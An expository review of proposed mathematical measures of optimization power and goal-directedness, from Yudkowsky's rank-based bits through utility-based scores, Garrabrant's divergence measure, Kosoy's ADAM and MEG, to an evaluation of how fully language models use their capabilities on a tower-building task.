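The steady agent has the better final state and the better worst state, while the erratic agent has the better median and peak. If the states have utilities from 0 to 7, the steady agent has the higher total, 20 to 19. If X6 is worth 6.5 instead of 6, the erratic agent wins by 20.5 to 20, even though the order of the states is the same. The share of time an agent spends in each state here takes the place of probability in a lottery.

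The 2024 critique makes the same point about trajectories in general. With only an ordering, we can summarize a trajectory by its minimum, its median or another quantile, but we have to choose which. A high quantile favours an agent that reaches a peak once, while a low one favours an agent that keeps conditions stable. We could require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but that would exclude an agent that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. If we divide the trajectory into episodes, we have to choose how long they are and how to score each one. We could also convert the states into bits and add those up, but then the bits would be hidden utilities and the agent would be maximizing a reward.

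Altair's answer, which the critique quotes, is never to combine states over time, because the goodness of earlier states is irrelevant given the goodness of later ones. If an agent values having seen something, its memory is part of the final state. Altair noticed that this answer runs into difficulty if we rank only states of the environment, because the ranking then leaves out the agent's memory.

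We also have to decide which state is final. *Defining optimization*, from Altair's research group Dovetail, discusses physical systems in which every trajectory eventually spreads over the whole space of possible states, so optimization can only be temporary. In such a system, an early score could be high, but a much later one would mostly reflect chance.

According to *Defining optimization*, researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and finding one is among Dovetail's core research problems. The group is willing to call any system that settles into a stable pattern an optimizer, but considers agents more interesting. It also mentions the cap on a water bottle, a tiny addition that greatly reduces the number of places where the water could end up. An ordering with "the water is in the bottle" at the top could give the cap a high score, though few people would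 call it an optimizer.

The 2024 critique ends with a suggestion, credited to Altair, to look for conditions under which an ordering of states determines at least an approximate ordering of trajectories. Dominance is one such condition. If only the share of time spent in each state matters, we can treat the shares as probabilities, and a trajectory that dominates another is better whatever the utilities. Neither the steady agent's trajectory nor the erratic agent's dominates the other, because the erratic agent spends more time at X6 or above but less at X4 or above.

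## Scores built from utility differences

If a ranking of outcomes contains too little information to score a lottery, we can try using the agent's utilities as well. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the score must not change under a positive affine transformation of the utilities. For example, an agent should get the same score for the same achievement whether we write its utilities for X0 to X7 as 0 to 7, 10 to 17 or 0 to 70.

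Psychologists and philosophers of science have long applied this test to other measurements. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) calls a numerical statement meaningful only if its truth is the same on every permissible scale. If yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F, today's is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit but 1.15 times in Celsius, so this ratio is not meaningful. But if the highs on three days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales.

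Utilities work the same way. X6's utility is 1.7 times the baseline average if the utilities run from 0 to 7, but only 1.2 times if they run from 10 to 17. On either scale, X6 provides five sevenths of the largest possible gain over the baseline average.

### Altair's rate of change

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair proposed measuring how fast an optimizer raises expected utility. Altair wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Altair also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because optimizers naturally improve themselves and get increasing returns.

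The plain rate of change fails the second requirement, since a constant rate gives only linear growth. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but the sign is wrong when expected utility is negative and falling. Altair tentatively settled on dividing by the absolute value:

OP = (rate of change of expected utility) ÷ |expected utility|.

*Optimisation Measures* adapts this to a single step by dividing the gain over the baseline by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. Securing X6 then scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change this score, but adding 10 to them lowers it to 0.19, and subtracting 3.5 leaves it undefined because the denominator becomes zero. Adding a constant can also reverse comparisons. If one project raises an agent's expected utility from 1 to 2 and another raises it from 4 to 6, the first scores 1 and the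 second 0.5. After we add 10 to every utility, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.14.

Altair recognised that the formula needs a natural zero and suggested having no resources, since an optimizer with nothing can do nothing. Altair admitted that utility would then have to involve more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Altair also suggested that an existing optimizer's expected utility is always positive. But an agent that would destroy itself to prevent a disaster prefers having no resources to some other outcomes. Those outcomes would have negative utility, so the agent's expected utility could easily be negative too.

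Readers also questioned the demand for exponential growth. One thought that exponential growth in utility should require increasing optimization power, and that constant power should produce slower growth. Another suggested dividing the gain by a standard deviation, which scales with the unit of utility and doesn't depend on where zero is set.

### Weighting the rank score by utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to keep Yudkowsky's logarithm while bringing in utilities. Yudkowsky's score uses the share of the baseline's probability that belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The new score uses their share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, w:

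OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ P(y)(u(y) − u(w)) for outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ P(y)(u(y) − u(w)) for all y ].

Adding a constant to the utilities leaves the differences unchanged, and multiplying the utilities by a positive number multiplies both sums by that number, so the score passes the test. In Armstrong's example, the utilities add up to 28, of which X6 and X7 contribute 13. X6 therefore scores log₂(28/13), or 1.11 bits, and X7 scores log₂(28/7), or 2 bits.

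The utilities now affect the score, but often in the wrong way. The post's aim was for the second best of three outcomes to score more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is only slightly better than the worst. But the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second best of three always scores 0 bits. Making the best outcome more valuable also lowers the score for achieving it. If X7 has a utility of 20 instead of 7, an agent that achieves it gets 1.04 bits instead of 2, and if X7 has a utility of ten trillion, the agent gets almost 0 bits.

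The post rejected the score for a different reason, its dependence on the worst outcome. It argued that we could make the score arbitrarily low by adding an outcome with zero probability and a very negative utility. Almost all of the baseline's utility above the worst outcome would then come from avoiding something that had no chance of happening.

The formula's dependence on the worst state is a real fault, but it doesn't send the score to zero. If we add an impossible state worth −1,000, the eight real states are all worth 1,000 to 1,007 more than the worst, so weighting by utility makes almost no difference. X6's score rises from 1.11 bits to just under the 2 bits it gets from Yudkowsky's original formula.

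The argument does apply to a simpler score, the logarithm of the agent's utility divided by the baseline's, with both measured from the worst outcome. On this score, X6 gets log₂(6/3.5), or 0.78 bits. Adding the impossible state reduces this to log₂(1,006/1,003.5), or 0.004 bits, and a worse impossible state would bring it as close to zero as we like. Neither formula works if we measure utility from the baseline average instead, because we would then have to divide by zero.

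### Expected utility as description length

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found a more direct connection between utilities and bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes it treats as probable, using −log₂ q bits for an outcome with probability q. Wentworth's idea was to choose these probabilities to match the agent's preferences instead of the facts. In the version in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so

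description length of x = log₂(Σ 2^u(y)) − u(x),

where the sum covers all outcomes y. The first term is the same for every x, and each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the average length of the description of what happens.

In Armstrong's example, the sum is 255, so describing X7 takes 0.99 bits, X6 takes 1.99, and X0 takes 7.99. The baseline takes 4.49 bits on average. Securing X6 therefore saves 2.5 bits, which equals its gain in utility. If we double the utilities, it saves 5 bits. Because the bits saved always equal the utility gained, they don't provide a separate scale for achievement.

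A reader suggested that for real systems, which often choose the better option only most of the time, the absolute scale might show how large a utility difference has to be before the system acts on it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gets this scale from behaviour. In its example, a mouse can go towards or away from some cheese, with utility 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The paper measures how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it wants the cheese than by guessing at random.

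If we predict each move with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, doubling the utilities makes the predictions more confident. A mouse that always gets the cheese then seems more goal-directed, although it hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the utilities by an adjustable number and choosing the value that best predicts the mouse. For a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, doubling the utilities halves the best value, so the predictions stay the same. The resulting score passes the affine test, but it measures how well a goal explains behaviour, not how much the agent achieved, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it.

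### Six conditions for a score

In *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel moved from testing individual formulas to listing six formal conditions that any good score must meet. Here, S(P, L, u) is the score of an agent with utility function u that replaces the baseline P with the lottery L, and EU is expected utility under u.

| Condition | In symbols | Yudkowsky's score, averaged |
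|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the baseline, the lottery or the utilities never make the score jump | S is continuous in P, L and u | Fails |
| Changing the unit of utility makes no difference | S(P, L, αu) = S(P, L, u) for α > 0 | Meets |
| Changing the zero of utility makes no difference | S(P, L, u + β) = S(P, L, u) | Meets |
| Leaving expected utility unchanged scores zero | S(P, L, u) = 0 if EU(L) = EU(P) | Fails |
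| Higher expected utility always scores higher | S(P, L, u) > S(P, M, u) if EU(L) > EU(M) | Fails |
| The averaging rule holds | S(P, λL + (1 − λ)M, u) = λS(P, L, u) + (1 − λ)S(P, M, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | Meets |

Yudkowsky's score fails continuity because it jumps when two outcomes become tied. It fails the zero condition because an agent that leaves Armstrong's baseline unchanged gets 1.09 bits. It can also give a lower score to higher expected utility, as in the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The one-step version of Altair's formula fails when we change the zero point of utility.

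Proposition 1 of the post states that a score meets all six conditions exactly when

S(P, L, u) = the expected value of v under L,

where v is a positive affine transformation of u whose average over the baseline is zero. The choice of v may depend on P and on the preferences that u represents, as long as it varies continuously with them.

The proof starts with the averaging rule. Any lottery L is a mixture of certain outcomes, so its score is the expected value of v(x), the score for getting x with certainty. The second and third conditions ensure that v stays the same when we change the unit or zero of u.

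By the fifth condition, a lottery with a higher expected u also has a higher expected v. If two lotteries have the same expected u, they must have the same expected v, because otherwise we could mix a little of a better or worse outcome into one of them and violate the condition. So u and v rank all lotteries identically, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that v = a·u + b with a positive. Finally, the fourth condition requires the baseline to score zero, which makes b equal to −a·EU(P). The result is

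S(P, L, u) = a·(EU(L) − EU(P)).

The converse is easy to check. An expected value obeys the averaging rule automatically, and the requirements on v supply the other five conditions.

We have to exclude an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes from the proposition, or treat it separately. Suppose we shrink an ordinary agent's utilities towards zero. Its score for a given lottery has to stay the same, because we are only changing the unit. But when the utilities reach zero, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes and every lottery must score zero. A continuous score would therefore have to be zero for the original agent too.

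The post also had an informal seventh condition, that the score be "interesting and not weird". A score is weird if an impossible outcome can distort it. It is interesting if, roughly as Shannon's information does for probability, it gives us a new quantity that leads to insights we wouldn't easily get from utilities alone. A score that meets the first six conditions is just the gain in expected utility, measured in some unit. The post treats this as moderately strong evidence that no score meets all seven, but leaves open that some clever choice of unit might be interesting.

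### Choosing the unit

The factor a must cancel the unit of u, so we can think of 1/a as a natural unit of utility. *Optimisation Measures* uses the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes as this unit, which works for any agent that prefers the first outcome to the second. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already recommended replacing bits with a score linear in utility, either by counting standard deviations of improvement over the baseline or by setting the score of the best outcome to 1. The table shows these two units for Armstrong's example, along with the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes.

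| Result | Unit: best minus worst | Unit: best minus baseline average | Unit: standard deviation of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | −0.50 | −1 | −1.53 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of X4 or X7 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| X6 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| X7 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.53 |

All three units rank lotteries correctly. They also give a certain X5 a slightly negative score if X7 is worth 20, as they should.

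The choice of unit matters when we compare agents with different goals or baselines. Suppose two agents each succeed at a task where only success matters. Without them, the chance of success would have been one in two for the first task and one in a million for the second. Both agents score 1 if we measure their gains as a fraction of the best possible gain. If we use standard deviations instead, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 1,000.

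Philosophers face the same choice when they compare moral theories that each have their own unit of value. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours giving every theory the same variance, which means using the standard deviation as the unit. It argues that this best captures the idea of giving each theory an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five methods and finds that only the difference between best and worst meets all its conditions, "despite its crudeness". So even plausible general principles don't lead to a single unit.

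The difference between best and worst also has the weakness for which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the weighted score. Adding an impossible state worth −1,000 reduces X6's score from 0.36 to 0.002. Impossible states don't affect the standard deviation, because they add nothing to the baseline's variance.

Some readers doubted that comparisons between different goals make sense. One imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task, and asked whether they should score the same because they are equally capable or whether the first should score higher because it succeeds. The reply was that the easy task probably gives the first agent more optimization power. That is reasonable for a score of achievement, but it means we can't use the score to measure ability.

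### Garrabrant's least disturbance

If the six conditions lead back to expected utility, a new kind of score must violate one of them. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the averaging rule. His proposal uses a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well as the agent did.

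*Optimisation Measures* measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/R(x)).

D(P‖R) is zero when P and R are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. The score of L is the smallest value of D(P‖R) among all lotteries R with EU(R) ≥ EU(L), so an agent doesn't score higher by disturbing the world more than is necessary to achieve EU(L).

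Suppose there are two outcomes, each with a baseline probability of 50%, and an agent raises the chance of the better one to 90%. The closest lottery that is at least as good is the agent's own, so the score is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between doing this and doing nothing, the better outcome has a 70% chance and the score is 0.13 bits. The averaging rule would give 0.37 bits.

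| Chance of the better outcome | Least D(P‖R), in bits | Least D(R‖P), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

When the best outcome is certain, the score is infinite, as it was on the lottery simplex, because the formula divides by the probability of the worse outcome, which is zero. Each tenfold reduction in a small failure rate raises the score by about 1.7 bits.

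The last column uses the reversed divergence, from R to P, which removes the infinity. If there is a single best outcome, the only lottery as good as getting it for certain is the one that gives it with probability 1. That lottery's reversed divergence from the baseline is −log₂ P(best outcome), which is Yudkowsky's score. In Armstrong's example, X7 again gets 3 bits.

For other certain outcomes, the reversed score can't exceed Yudkowsky's. If we keep only the baseline outcomes at least as good as x and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, we get a lottery at least as good as x whose reversed divergence from the baseline equals Yudkowsky's score for x. Some other lottery at least as good as x may have a smaller divergence, so the reversed score can be lower. X6 gets 1.01 bits instead of 2. An even chance of X4 or X7 gets 0.60 bits, so the reversed score ranks it below X6, as expected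 utility does.

The reversed score also keeps Yudkowsky's interpretation in terms of surprise. If we drew from the baseline a hundred times, the chance of the average utility reaching 6 would be very roughly 2 to the power of −101, or 1.01 bits of surprise per draw. The score is infinite only if the agent achieves something that the baseline couldn't produce or match in expected utility.

*Optimisation Measures* describes Garrabrant's original score as interesting and "not obviously weird". But an impossible outcome can distort this score too, if the outcome is wonderful instead of terrible. Suppose the outcomes in the two-outcome case are worth 0 and 1, and we add a third worth 1,000 that neither the agent nor the baseline could produce. Giving this outcome a 0.04% chance raises the baseline's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9, the same as a 90% chance of the better original outcome. That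 lottery has a divergence of only 0.0006 bits, so the agent's score falls from 0.74 to at most 0.0006. The reversed score doesn't change, because the reversed divergence is infinite for any lottery that gives probability to an outcome that is impossible in the baseline.

Garrabrant's score gives zero to any agent that makes things worse, so the post adds a negative part. When expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest divergence needed to get from the agent's lottery back to one at least as good as the baseline. The extended score meets every condition except the averaging rule, but it treats gains and losses very differently. In the two-outcome case, certainty of the better outcome scores infinity, while certainty of the worse one scores −1 bit. The post explains that the negative part is meant for accidental damage. For an agent that deliberately made things worse, the score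 would instead be minus the smallest divergence needed to do at least as badly, so certainty of the worse outcome would score minus infinity.

MacDermott and colleagues later arrived at a measure that, in their mouse example, equals the reversed divergence between an 80% chance and an even chance. The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in natural-log units, or 0.28 bits.

### Doubts about the search

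A reader objected to tying the score to expected utility at all. Robbing someone at gunpoint and escaping may be harder than getting a menial job, but if the job pays more, an agent that wants money gets a higher score for taking it. MacDermott replied that we might want to give credit only for useful optimization. This is a fair answer if the score is meant to measure goal achievement, but Yudkowsky originally wanted to measure how improbable a result is.

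*Optimisation Measures* ends with two doubts. Altair might be right that optimization has nothing to do with utilities, and the analogy with information theory might be superficial, since it is hard to judge a proposed score without a definite use for it. The post recommends studying sequences of achievements next, because Shannon required the information from independent events to add up. One possible condition is that the scores for going from one distribution to a second and from the second to a third should add up to the score for going directly from the first to the third. Garrabrant's score fails this. Raising the chance of the better outcome from 50% to 70% scores 0.13 bits and raising it from 70% to 90% scores 0.22, but going directly from 50% to 90% scores 0.74. Gains in expected utility do add up, as long as we use the same unit throughout.

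The most basic doubt in the post is that utility may already be the right measure of goal achievement. Shannon had to construct a measure of information because probabilities don't measure it directly, but utilities already measure how well an agent has done by its own standards.

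## Scoring policies by the rank of their expected utility

We can use a rank score even if we know an agent's utilities. We list the policies the agent could have chosen, rank them by expected utility, and score the agent by how high its policy ranks. A *policy* is a plan that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might face. It usually leads to a lottery over outcomes, because the agent doesn't control everything that happens.

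Yudkowsky suggested this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If someone knows a plan's likely consequences, or has measured them repeatedly, and has a utility function "rather than just a preference ordering", they can ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. He then applies the idea to devices. We can call a Toyota Corolla an optimized object because it serves its owner's goals well, even if the owner values the car little for its own sake.

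A reader of Armstrong's critique proposed a similar way to handle lotteries. The reader thought many of the problems came from starting with final states of the world, and suggested ranking the outputs a system can produce instead. This ranking leaves out any lottery in Armstrong's simplex that no output leads to.

Ranking policies also avoids a problem with the baseline. Armstrong noticed that a full description of a final state includes whether the agent exists in it. If the agent would never allow X2, then X2 with the agent present is an impossible state, and it is unclear why it should count as the same state as X2 without the agent. When we compare policies, the agent is always present and only its behaviour changes.

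The score of a policy π is

score(π) = −log₂ (share of policies with expected utility at least as high as π's).

### Four policies

Suppose the agent in the eight-state example has four policies, which we count equally. The last two columns show what happens if we raise the utility of X7 from 7 to ten trillion.

| Policy | Expected utility | Score in bits | Expected utility, X7 raised | Score in bits, X7 raised |
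|---|---|---|---|---|
| X6 for certain | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.42 |
| X4 or X7 at even odds | 5.5 | 1 | 5 trillion + 2 | 2 |
| X0 or X7 at even odds | 3.5 | 0.42 | 5 trillion | 1 |
| X3 for certain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The policy score for securing X6 depends on how valuable X7 is, unlike Yudkowsky's score for X6. It falls to 1 bit once X7 is worth more than 8, because the gamble between X4 and X7 is then better than securing X6. It falls to 0.42 bits once X7 is worth more than 12, because the gamble between X0 and X7 is then better too.

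We can't calculate these scores from the order of the states alone. Stochastic dominance settles only three of the six comparisons between the policies: X6 beats X3, and the gamble between X4 and X7 beats both X3 and the gamble between X0 and X7. The other three depend on the spacing of the utilities. For example, if we replace every utility by its square root, the states keep their order, but securing X3 now has an expected utility of 1.73 and the gamble between X0 and X7 only 1.32, so those two policies swap ranks.

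Luck doesn't affect the score. An agent that gambles between X0 and X7 gets 0.42 bits whether it ends up with X7 or X0.

The score still ignores how much better one policy is than another. Once X7 is worth more than 12, raising its value further doesn't change the scores. When X7 is worth ten trillion, the two gambles differ by only 2 units of utility, but their scores differ by a full bit. The worse gamble beats X6 by about five trillion units, yet scores only 0.58 bits higher. The sizes of the utilities affect each policy's expected utility, but ranking the policies discards how far apart their expected utilities are.

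Comparing an agent only with its own options also changes what the score measures. Armstrong remarked that under Yudkowsky's score an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Suppose the king's four policies lead to X4, X5, X6 and X7, and he picks X4, the worst of them. The peasant's policies lead to X0, X1, X2 and X3, and she picks X3, the best of hers. The king gets the better state, but he scores 0 bits and she scores 2. This is reasonable if we want to measure how well they chose, but to measure what they achieved, we need to compare both with the same set of policies.

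### Choosing a measure over policies

Adding policies to the list can't reverse the order of two policies already on it, because the share of policies at least as good as a given policy is never larger for the one with higher expected utility. This improves on averaging positions, where adding an outcome that neither option could produce could reverse a comparison. But the number of bits still depends on how we count policies. Suppose the agent can secure X3 in seven ways that differ only in which hat it wears. There are now ten policies, so securing X6 scores 3.32 bits instead of 2, although the agent's choice is no more impressive.

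One remedy is to give simpler policies more weight. We choose a programming language and weight each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The extra policies with hats then add little, because specifying a hat makes the program longer. A policy also can't score more than the length of the shortest program that produces it, since that program's weight is part of the share.

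Weighting by simplicity also helps answer the complaint that a machine gets more bits for solving the same puzzle again. If we count every possible sequence of choices equally, a machine that always solves the eight-position puzzle scores 300 bits for a hundred runs. If we weight by simplicity instead, and a 40-bit program can make the best choice every time, the score never exceeds 40 bits, however many runs there are. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes two views of the chess computer Deep Blue that match these counts. Deep Blue's programmers only had to optimize once, while the program has to optimize each game separately.

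However, the weights depend on the programming language. Switching to another general-purpose language changes the length of the shortest programs by at most a constant. This hardly matters for a score of a million bits, but it could easily change the order of magnitude of the scores in the four-policy example.

We could also weight policies by how likely a competent person would be to choose them. Yudkowsky observed that people tend to judge solutions this way, giving little credit for those they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. If a competent person would secure X6 half the time, securing it scores only 1 bit.

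Allowing the agent to randomize brings back infinite scores. If it can toss biased coins to choose among the four policies, its options form a simplex with one policy at each corner. Under a uniform measure, securing X6 then scores infinity, as X7 did on Armstrong's simplex. The gamble between X4 and X7 scores 4.9 bits, and the gamble between X0 and X7 scores 0.05 bits. Armstrong's objection that a lottery isn't an outcome doesn't apply here, since the agent could choose any of these mixtures.

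We can avoid it by giving positive weight to individual policies. For example, we could divide half the weight equally among the four original policies and spread the other half uniformly over the mixtures. Securing X6 then has a weight of 1/8 and scores 3 bits, and policies that almost always secure X6 score just under 3. A simplicity prior also keeps the score of every computable policy finite, because it gives every program positive weight.

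### When we don't know which policy is running

The averaging rule fails for policies for the same reason it fails for outcomes. Suppose we know that an agent is securing either X6 or X3, and we consider the two equally likely. The average score is 1 bit, the same as for the gamble between X4 and X7, but the expected utility is 4.5, compared with 5.5 for the gamble. If we think there is a 60% chance that the agent is securing X6, the average score rises to 1.2 bits, which is higher than the gamble's, although the expected utility is 4.8, which is still lower than the gamble's.

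We could instead calculate the expected utility of the uncertain policy and find its place in the ranking. With only four policies, the even mixture still gets 1 bit and still ties with the gamble, because no policy on the list has an expected utility between 4.5 and 5.5. If we include all the coin tosses with a uniform measure, the mixture scores 1 bit and the gamble 4.9, which is the right order.

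### Kosoy's definition of intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, uses a score of this form to define intelligence relative to a utility function. The definition requires two probability distributions. One, ζ, is over the environments the agent might be in, and we use it to calculate each policy's expected utility. The other, ξ, is over policies. The intelligence of an agent with policy π and utility function U is then

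g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a policy drawn from ξ has expected utility at least as high as π's).

If ξ gives equal weight to the four policies in the example, g is the score in the table. Kosoy suggests using simplicity priors for both distributions.

We can also use the definition to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, by weighting each possible utility function by 2^g × 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe the function. Suppose we see the agent secure X6. If its utilities run from 0 to 7, this scores 2 bits, so the first factor is 4. If X7 is instead worth ten trillion, securing X6 scores 0.42 bits and the factor is 4/3. The first function is therefore three times as probable as the second if both are equally simple. If the first took two more bits to describe, the second would be favoured by four to three.

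The complexity penalty keeps us from attributing to the agent a goal made to fit its behaviour, as in the example of the mind said to want one particular string of coin flips.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 research plan, develops this into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which doesn't require us to know the agent's goal in advance. For each goal and prior, ADAM takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the agent and subtracts the bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The score is the largest result over all goals and priors. A program of length n has weight 2^(−n) under a simplicity prior, so its length plays the same role as the negative logarithm of a share. The plan also describes versions that draw policies at random, and leaves open whether they give the same scores up to a constant.

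A computable policy's ADAM score can't be much higher than the number of bits in its shortest description. Kosoy therefore interprets the score roughly as the number of those bits that contribute to the policy's agency. A long random list of actions takes many bits to describe, but Kosoy expects most such policies to have little agency, and has conjectured a formal version of this. The score is infinite for AIXI, an idealized, uncomputable agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments.

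Kosoy hopes that an AI could eventually use such a measure to identify its user in its model of the world, infer what the user wants and pursue it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that we can presumably infer a utility function exactly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, but a user with such a high score would already be acting optimally and wouldn't need help. For a real user, mistakes in the inferred goal might outweigh the AI's greater ability to pursue it.

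### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Another reader of Armstrong's critique suggested measuring an agent by the selection process that would best explain its choice. Suppose a process draws N policies at random and keeps the best. In the four-policy example, the chance that it keeps the gamble between X4 and X7 is 25% for N = 1, 31% for N = 2 and 30% for N = 3, so the best estimate is N = 2. Its base-2 logarithm is 1, the same as the gamble's score in bits. But if the agent secures X6, the likelihood keeps rising with N, so a single perfect choice gives no finite estimate of N.

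The same reader also considered a process that favours better options exponentially. MacDermott and colleagues use this model in *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, the measure behind the example of the mouse and the cheese. For each level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. With a single decision, this means choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is the adjustable number in the mouse example. With β set to its best-fitting value, the score in bits is

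MEG = (highest average value of log₂ of the predicted probability) + log₂ (number of options).

With four options, an agent that secures X6 scores 2 bits, because a very large β gives that choice a probability of nearly 100%. For an agent that gambles between X4 and X7, the best β is about 0.8, which gives that choice a probability of only 35%, so the score is log₂(4 × 0.35), or about 0.5 bits. Because β can be negative, an agent that secures X3, the worst option, also scores 2 bits, like the mouse that always avoids the cheese. Gambling between X0 and X7 scores 0.5 bits. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative if the agent does worse than random.

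MEG keeps scores finite even though it allows randomized policies. It compares the agent's actions with uniformly random actions, so the score for one decision can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options. It also handles mixtures better. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between X6 and X3, its expected utility is 4.5, the same as for a uniformly random choice among all four options. The best value of β is then zero, and so is the score.

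MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its MEG score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal agent each time. The score fell as the task became easier, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. A policy rank score would fall for the same reason. But the MEG score stayed high when the researchers searched over possible goals instead of assuming the true one, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards them.

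A search over goals can give every deterministic policy the maximum score, because each one maximizes some utility function over its own actions. Kosoy handles this problem with a penalty for complexity. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the utility function depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position. The result depends heavily on that choice, and they warn that a low score may only mean we have measured the wrong variables.

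*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. In one of its examples, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good and wandering is the same as optimal cheese-seeking. MEG gives every policy zero when the agent can't affect the utility, so this isn't a serious problem for it. A policy rank score also gives every policy zero in this case, because they all tie.

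Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is harder to answer. If both mice want the same piece of cheese, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, and the other may be reasoning about the first. We can't calculate a policy's expected utility without assuming something about how the other mouse chooses. They also ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. If the agent behaves the same way under both goals, we can't use a score based only on its behaviour to distinguish them.

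### Averaging rewards instead of ranking policies

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't use ranks at all. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* describes it as how well an agent does on average in an environment specified by a random program. In symbols, the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there.

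The measure satisfies the averaging rule because it is an average of expected rewards. Suppose the reward in one environment is one seventh of the utility in Armstrong's example. Before we apply the environment's weight, securing X6 is worth 0.86, securing X3 is worth 0.43, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.64. The gamble between X4 and X7 is worth 0.79, so the tie in bits disappears.

But the environments supply the rewards, so this measures how well an agent pursues whatever reward it receives. An agent with other goals may score badly even if it achieves them well. The rewards also have to be on a common scale across environments. Kosoy objects that the choice of programming language can drastically affect the score. In some languages, the simplest environments permanently punish an agent for taking any action but one, so the agent with the highest score keeps repeating that action.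 Changing the language changes an ADAM score by at most a constant, because ADAM searches over priors instead of fixing one.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, also use expected rewards, but for a given task. They measure how far an agent gets from random performance towards the best it could do with its own capabilities:

GD = (agent's expected reward − random policy's) ÷ (best expected reward within its capabilities − random policy's).

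If the agent is capable of all four policies in the example, the denominator is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The table compares the results with the policy rank score and the variant of MEG that can be negative.

| Policy | Rank score in bits | MEG in bits, with sign | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| X6 for certain | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X4 or X7 at even odds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Coin toss between X6 and X3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X0 or X7 at even odds | 0.42 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
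| X3 for certain | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Only GD rises in proportion to expected utility. If X7 is worth ten trillion, both gambles have a GD of almost exactly 1, but their rank scores still differ by one bit. If the agent can't secure X6, gambling between X4 and X7 is the best it can do and has a GD of 1.

To apply the formula to language models, Everitt and colleagues had to estimate what each model was capable of. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They first asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be with errors of that size. The eight models they tested in spring 2025 often fell short of the simulated heights, typically because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.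 Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

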